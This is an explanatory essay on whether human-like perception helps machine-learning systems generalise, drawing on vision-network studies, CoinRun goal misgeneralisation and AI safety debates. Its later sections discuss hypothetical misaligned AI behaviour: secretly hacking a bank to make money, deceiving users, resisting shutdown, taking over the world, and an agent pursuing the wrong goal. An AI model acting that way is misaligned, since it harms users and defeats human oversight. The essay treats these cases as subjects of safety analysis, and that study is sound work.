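Lidar takes measurements that people make badly, so extra sensors make sense for driving wherever their benefit justifies their cost. But a car with 23 sensors still has to work out what matters, such as a ball rather than the parked cars, and it may need more computing to do so because it has more data to sort through.

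Such a car also needs some model of human perception, even if its own perception barely resembles it. Sminchisescu argues that a machine sharing a space with people should represent what they are likely to see, miss or misjudge. For example, a car's lidar can precisely locate an oncoming driver who is dazzled by low sun and can't see the car at all. The safe decision at a junction then depends on what that driver can see.

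## Whether human-like perception leads to sensible generalisation

A network trained to detect pneumonia can learn to recognise a hospital's scanner instead, and then pass every test at that hospital but fail at the next one. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue that many failures of neural networks come from learning shortcuts like this. A doctor would not diagnose pneumonia from the make of the scanner, so one possible remedy is to make machines notice what people notice. They might then learn the rules that people learn and behave sensibly in situations their training never covered.

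### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose engineers train a network to tell mugs from saucepans, and every mug in the training pictures is ceramic and every saucepan is steel. A rule based on shape and a rule based on texture both give the right answer every time, so more pictures of the same kind can't show which rule is correct. A picture of a steel camping mug can, because it is a mug according to the shape rule and a saucepan according to the texture rule.

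Which rule the network learns depends on how strongly each cue registers. Let shape *s* and texture *t* each be +1 for a mug and −1 for a saucepan, and let the network receive them at strengths *a* and *b*. Its output is

*u* *a* *s* + *v* *b* *t*,

where *u* and *v* are weights that start at zero, and a positive output means "mug". In the training pictures *s* and *t* are always equal, so any weights with *ua* + *vb* = 1 fit perfectly. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to the strength of its cue, and it ends at

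*u* = *a* / (*a*² + *b*²) and *v* = *b* / (*a*² + *b*²).

If texture registers twice as strongly as shape (*a* = 1, *b* = 2), the output is 0.2*s* + 0.8*t*. For the steel mug this gives 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so the network classifies it as a saucepan. If the strengths are reversed, the output is +0.6 and the network classifies it as a mug. Both networks had the same training pictures and made no errors in training.

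People rely heavily on shape when they name objects, which corresponds to a large *a*. A network with the same emphasis would get the camping mug right. But adding a few steel mugs to the training set would have the same effect without changing the network's perception, because only *v* = 0 would then fit every picture. The human emphasis can also be wrong for the task, as at a recycling plant that sorts by material, where the network that ignores shape does better.

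### The coin at the end of the level

Goals can be ambiguous in the same way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an experiment with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player, a trained program called an agent, starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that had learned to seek the coin would have earned the same reward as one that had learned to reach the wall.

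When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. The distinction matters for safety because an agent that still dodges enemies well can pursue the wrong goal effectively.

The reward was correct, since the agent received it for collecting the coin, not for reaching the wall. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates the result and reports a simple remedy. When the coin could appear anywhere in the last 20% of the level during training, the agent learned to collect it wherever it was.

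It is hard to tell how much the coin influenced the original agent's behaviour. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of them, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. An agent running to the right presumably bumps into many coins on the way, and the remaining difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive. The 2021 study, however, found that its agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that ignored it would have.

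Better vision wouldn't necessarily have helped, because the agent could have detected every coin perfectly and still treated them as irrelevant. A person would probably go for the coin, but largely because coins are prizes in other games. Human-like perception would prevent this kind of error only if it included such knowledge of what things are for. *CoinRun* also describes an agent that kept learning in the changed levels without being told its score there, and went back for coins that the standard agent left behind. Experience of new conditions can therefore help even without rewards.

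### Do more human-like networks generalise better?

The best-known attempt to answer this is by Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*. Few-shot learning means learning a new category from a handful of examples. They began with a theory in which a teacher tells a student where a new object belongs by answering questions such as "Is it more like a mug or a saucepan?" If the student would answer a share ε of such questions differently from the teacher, each answer gives the student only

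*C* = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of answers the student needs grows as 1/*C*. A student who disagrees with the teacher on 10% of questions needs about 1.9 times as many answers as one who always agrees. At 25% the figure is 5.3, and at 50% the answers are useless. Beyond that point they become useful again, because a student who disagrees 90% of the time can simply reverse whatever the teacher says. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which students with medium alignment learn worst.

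Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 vision networks, using more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. The networks most aligned with people learned new categories best, whether they had one example of each or 80. The table shows how accurately three groups of networks recognised unusual pictures. The middle group is the five networks closest to average alignment.

| Pictures | Five most aligned | Middle five | Five least aligned |
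|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys, statues and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

The differences are large, but these averages don't account for some networks being better at recognising objects in general. When Sucholutsky and Griffiths corrected for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlations between success on these pictures and distance from average alignment were 0.11 to 0.24, explaining at most 6% of the variance. The link was stronger for learning from a single example, explaining about 20% of the variance. It was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the pictures people had judged.

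The left side of the U is also less secure than its match with the theory suggests. In the theory, learning is worst when teacher and student disagree on exactly half of the questions, and a student who disagrees on more than half does well only by reversing the answers. The measured U instead has its lowest point near the average alignment of the networks tested, whatever that average is. One family of networks, BEiT, had very low alignment throughout and was good at few-shot learning, so part of the U may reflect how engineers built and trained particular families.

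Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that alignment with people is often sufficient for good generalisation but not necessary. The BEiT networks are evidence that it isn't necessary. But a correlation can't show that alignment is sufficient, because something else may produce both alignment and good generalisation. One possible cause is initial training on a larger version of ImageNet, since the networks in the study that had this training scored higher on both.

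The relationship can reverse when alignment is measured differently. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (2025) compared networks with people's judgements of distorted photographs. Larger networks, longer training and stronger regularisation usually make a classifier more accurate, but all of them made it less human-like on this measure. Judging how bad a scratchy or blurred photograph looks is a different task from judging whether a dog is more like a fish or a fern, and a network may need to ignore the distortion to do the second task well.

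The evidence on resistance to adversarial examples is similarly mixed. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, scored 118 networks on 106 benchmarks and attacked them with pixel changes of at most one level out of 255. A network's average match with brain recordings explained up to 13% of the variance in how well it withstood the attacks. Its average match with human behaviour explained 7%, and only for the weakest attacks. Against stronger attacks, networks that did well on the behavioural benchmarks were often easier to fool.

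A few individual benchmarks predicted resistance much better than these averages did. They included how well a network matched the responses of V1 and V2 neurons to textures, and several tests with images in which shape and texture conflict. Hoak and colleagues describe this as a preference for texture over shape, which is confusing because the conflict tests they name give higher scores to networks that rely on shape. Their result therefore fits the idea that networks that rely on shape, as humans do, tend to be more robust, though adversarial training could cause both the reliance on shape and the robustness.

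### What happens when engineers change the alignment

To find out whether human-like perception causes better generalisation, researchers have to make a network more human-like and see what else changes. Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?*, did this using people's judgements of computer-generated pictures. People saw a reference picture and two variations, which differed in ways such as pose, layout, colour or the number of objects, and chose the one more like the reference. The researchers kept only the cases where everyone agreed.

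They then adjusted several existing networks to reduce the penalty

max(0, 0.05 − Δ),

where Δ is how much closer to the reference the network places the picture that people chose. The penalty disappears once that picture is closer by a margin of 0.05, so the network has no reason to exaggerate the difference.

The adjusted networks were better at several tasks that nobody had trained them for:

- In counting objects, they improved on 35 of 36 comparisons with the original networks.
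- In dividing a picture into its parts, they improved on 16 of 20.
- In estimating depth, they improved on 27 of 36.
- In finding the same item of clothing in a shop's photographs, the top match was right 23.4% of the time for the best system, up from 13.5%.

The depth experiments included a test of generalisation in the strict sense, with training and test scenes from different collections. One network, DINO, improved on all six error measures. DINOv2 improved on three and got worse on the other three.

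The same training often made networks worse at classifying natural photographs, including flowers and pet breeds. Two breeds of dog in the same pose look alike, and a network that has learned to place such pictures close together will be worse at telling the breeds apart. AligNet, by contrast, greatly improved DINOv2's accuracy on pets. It was based on human choices about what kinds of things belong together, which is closer to what classification requires.

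To check whether any extra training would have done as well, Sundaram and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same number of examples from other collections. Neither judgements of blurred or otherwise distorted patches nor ordinary ImageNet categories made much difference. Odd-one-out choices from THINGS, the collection behind AligNet, made networks worse at counting and at finding clothes. The benefit therefore came from the particular judgements used in the original training, and it didn't extend to every task.

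The method of training matters too. According to *Human-Aligned Image Models Improve Visual Decoding from the Brain* (2025), simple ways of fitting a network to human similarity judgements make it worse at other tasks. The gLocal method avoids this by changing how a network arranges broad groups of pictures while preserving the arrangement within each group. AligNet penalises large changes for a similar reason. The lack of such a safeguard may partly explain why training on THINGS did harm in Sundaram and colleagues' experiment.

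These experiments are better evidence than the correlations. Together with AligNet and the infant-eyesight training, they show that human-like perception can improve generalisation. The improvement depends on whether the judgements used in training concern the distinctions the task requires. Someone building a counting system should therefore copy different aspects of human perception from someone building a dog-breed classifier.

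### How far a new word extends

A child who learns the word "mug" from one example has to work out what else the word covers. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied how vision-language models and adults do this. They made pictures of 90 things, of which 30 were familiar, 30 combined familiar things (such as a boar and a toaster) and 30 resembled nothing real. They gave each one an invented name, such as "blomwich" for a chair. They then altered each picture in 11 ways, such as removing parts, bending the shape or changing the texture, each in up to 20 steps.

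Five models and 30 people rated from 1 to 7 whether an original and an altered version shown beside it could have the same name. The people gave 2,400 ratings. The models' ratings largely matched people's on which changes matter. Adding or removing parts lowered the ratings most, followed by changes to the overall shape, while colour and texture mattered much less. The rank correlation between a model's ratings and people's ranged from about 0.69 to 0.93, depending on the model and the kind of change.

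But the models kept accepting the name long after people had stopped. After ten steps of removing parts or deforming the shape, people's average rating was below 3, meaning they disagreed, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

A high rank correlation can hide this difference because it doesn't measure the point at which an observer stops accepting objects. Suppose people rate five increasingly altered objects 7, 5, 3, 2 and 1, and a model rates them 7, 6.5, 6, 5.5 and 5. The rank correlation is perfect, but if a rating above 4 counts as acceptance, people accept two of the objects and the model accepts all five.

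People also used what they already knew. By the last step, they rated altered versions of the unreal objects about two points lower than altered versions of familiar ones, while the models' ratings hardly differed between the two. People know that a chair with a missing leg is still a chair, but they have no such knowledge of what makes something a dax. Tür and colleagues suggest that people think of familiar categories as having an underlying nature that survives changes in appearance, while the models' ratings mostly depend on visual similarity.

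The models' high ratings may partly reflect a tendency to agree. When the researchers showed one of them, Qwen2-VL, pairs of entirely different objects, it rated 30% of the pairs 6 out of 7. They didn't run this check on the other four. They also inspected 100 of the more heavily altered pictures and found 18 faulty. All five models are small or have since been replaced, and newer models' judgements may be closer to people's.

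Whether overextending a word is dangerous depends on how people use it. If someone tells a household robot never to heat a dax, a robot that applies the word too broadly will be overcautious. If someone tells it that it may throw away any dax, the same error could lead it to throw away something valuable. If a model overextends a word but still orders cases correctly, engineers can partly correct the error by requiring a higher rating before the model acts. In the example above, a threshold of 6.25 would make the model accept the same two objects as people do. But no threshold will make a model reliable if it gives high ratings to things that have nothing in common.

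### Does safety depend on generalising like a person?

In 2018, two researchers debated this question in the comments under an online essay, *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, which calls an AI corrigible if it tries to help its user and keeps the user in control. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, had proposed that people teach an AI by breaking tasks into small pieces. The essay argues that an AI that learned only from these pieces would miss much of what people know about being helpful, because they can't put all of it into words, just as a translator knows more about a language than any list of rules contains.

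One of the two commenters was Christiano. The other was Alex Zhu, who posts as zhukeepa and whose side of related exchanges appears in *All of zhukeepa's Comments + Replies*. Zhu's position had four parts:

1. An AI needs to learn human representations in order to generalise as a human does.
2. For sufficiently general and open-ended tasks, it has to generalise in that way to be safe. Otherwise the likely result is a catastrophe caused by an innocent mistake.
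3. Many narrow tasks don't require this, including playing Go, proving theorems and much of engineering.
4. Open-ended tasks don't require it either, to the extent that people can break them down into such narrow ones.

An AI that is trying to help might still fail to recognise that its user would object to an action. For example, if asked to make money, it might secretly hack into a bank. Zhu framed the general problem as recognising important decisions. If a person would consider an action high-impact, the AI should recognise it as such with a probability of at least 1 − ε, so that it can ask first. It has to learn to do this from examples and generalise to situations unlike them. Even with ε at 1%, an AI that faced 1,000 such decisions would be expected to miss ten.

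Christiano agreed that AI systems will probably generalise differently from people, but denied that they need human representations to be safe. He thought safety shouldn't rest on detailed claims about how an AI will generalise to new situations. In his view, an AI has to perform well only in the kinds of situation it was trained on, and elsewhere it has to avoid actively working against its users. He doubted that making an AI generalise like a human was an especially promising way to keep it from working against them.

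Much of the disagreement was about how common catastrophic innocent mistakes would be. Christiano considered them rare, arguing that an AI could recognise most momentous decisions from simple considerations, such as whether an action is irreversible or uses up a lot of resources. An AI wouldn't need refined human judgement to see that signing away all future freedom of action is a big step, and one that couldn't see this would have to be very clever in some ways and "implausibly dumb in others". He also pointed out that human-like generalisation would do little to prevent the catastrophic mistakes he did worry about, such as accidentally starting a nuclear war, because people could make them too.

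Later experiments partly support both sides. Tür and colleagues' models could rank altered objects much as people do but put the cutoff in a different place. Zhu feared this sort of error in judging what counts as high-impact. But Christiano's approach doesn't need the AI's cutoff to match the human one exactly. An AI can ask about anything that might be irreversible, and it will be safe as long as it errs on the side of asking. However, people may start to ignore the questions, as drivers do with an alarm that sounds too often.

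### How human-like a safe machine's motives must be

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes up a later version of the dispute in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He is responding to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AIs with a mix of strange drives that happened to earn rewards in training. They think a superintelligent AI with such drives would take over the world and pursue them as far as possible, and that the result would be worthless by human standards.

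Carlsmith isn't sure the drives will be so strange. Today's models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they acquire concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in their development. Evolution, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as a comparison, couldn't make people care directly about passing on their genes, because for most of history people had no concept of genes. But an AI can understand what honesty means without caring about it. Carlsmith claims only that having the concept early makes it more likely to shape what the AI wants.

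His main reply is that safety may not require human-like motives. If an AI will remake the world according to its own long-term goals, small errors in those goals could be disastrous. People can instead aim for AIs that follow instructions and reject options such as deceiving their users or resisting shutdown. Safety then depends on whether the AI refuses whenever such an option arises, and it could do so for reasons that would seem odd to us. Carlsmith compares this to image recognition. Networks classify pictures in ways that aren't quite human, and adversarial examples fool them, yet they are reliable enough for many practical uses, including on pictures unlike their training data.

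The comparison is weaker for a system that searches for ways to reach a goal. Reznik and colleagues needed a deliberate search to find their controversial images, because ordinary photographs seldom exposed the differences between networks and people. An AI that looks through thousands of plans for one its rules don't forbid is running a similar search on itself, and may find the cases in which its idea of "deception" differs from ours. Carlsmith acknowledges a version of this problem, and accepts that strange motives make an AI's behaviour in new situations harder for people to predict. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than people, but hopes they will be good enough in earlier systems, which could then help to find something better.

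Zhu and Carlsmith are partly discussing different problems. Zhu describes an AI that aims to help but misjudges what would count as helping, so better concepts would make it safer. Carlsmith describes an AI that may have excellent concepts but odd reasons for acting on them. Human-like perception addresses the first problem far more directly than the second.

### Values, human errors and oversight

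Two people can see a kitchen in the same way and want different things from it. A burglar and a homeowner both notice the silver teapot, and the burglar's human perception makes the theft easier. Sucholutsky and Griffiths call shared representations a precursor to shared values, which is a weaker claim than saying that shared representations produce shared values. They give the example of a 16th-century alchemist watching a modern chemist at work. The two know the same materials but understand them so differently that the alchemist would learn little from watching.

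People also generalise badly. The alchemist's eyes and brain were as human as the chemist's, but he still drew the wrong conclusions about metals. Geirhos and colleagues note that researchers in animal psychology and education have long known about problems like shortcut learning. They suggest that it may be common to all learning systems. For example, a student who memorises past exam answers does well until the questions change. Sucholutsky and Griffiths think that in some fields, such as protein folding and drug design, an AI should match the laws that govern the subject rather than the way people picture it. They also warn that a network trained on human judgements may absorb or amplify the social biases in them.

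Human-like concepts may also be useful because people can understand them. An engineer who could see that a network was responding to shiny metal would expect it to fail on a steel mug, and could correct it before anyone used it. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, published in May 2026, tested how well people understand the features of six vision networks, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity that responds to one kind of thing. The researchers showed people pictures that strongly activated a feature, then asked them either to click where the feature would respond in a new picture or to describe the feature in words. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

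People understood a network's features better when the network grouped broad categories as people do. Across the six networks, the rank correlation between this similarity in grouping and people's scores was 0.84 for clicking and 0.85 for how well their descriptions fitted the pictures. Agreement with people about fine visual differences had no clear relationship with either score. Neither did relying on the same parts of a picture, so a network can use the parts that people use and still represent them in a way people can't understand.

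These correlations are fragile because they come from only six networks. On a second set of judgements about broad categories they were 0.71 and 0.60, which could be due to chance. How tightly a feature was confined to one part of the picture was a better predictor than any kind of alignment. The researchers did not test whether making a network more human-like would make its features clearer, although the paper suggests training on odd-one-out choices for this purpose. AligNet's networks would be an obvious starting point for such a test.

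The study also found that people can't always tell when they have understood a feature. They were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 scored lowest on clicking and second lowest on how well the descriptions fitted. Someone who checked a network by interpreting its features could be confident that it had learned to recognise mugs when it had actually learned to recognise glazed ceramic.
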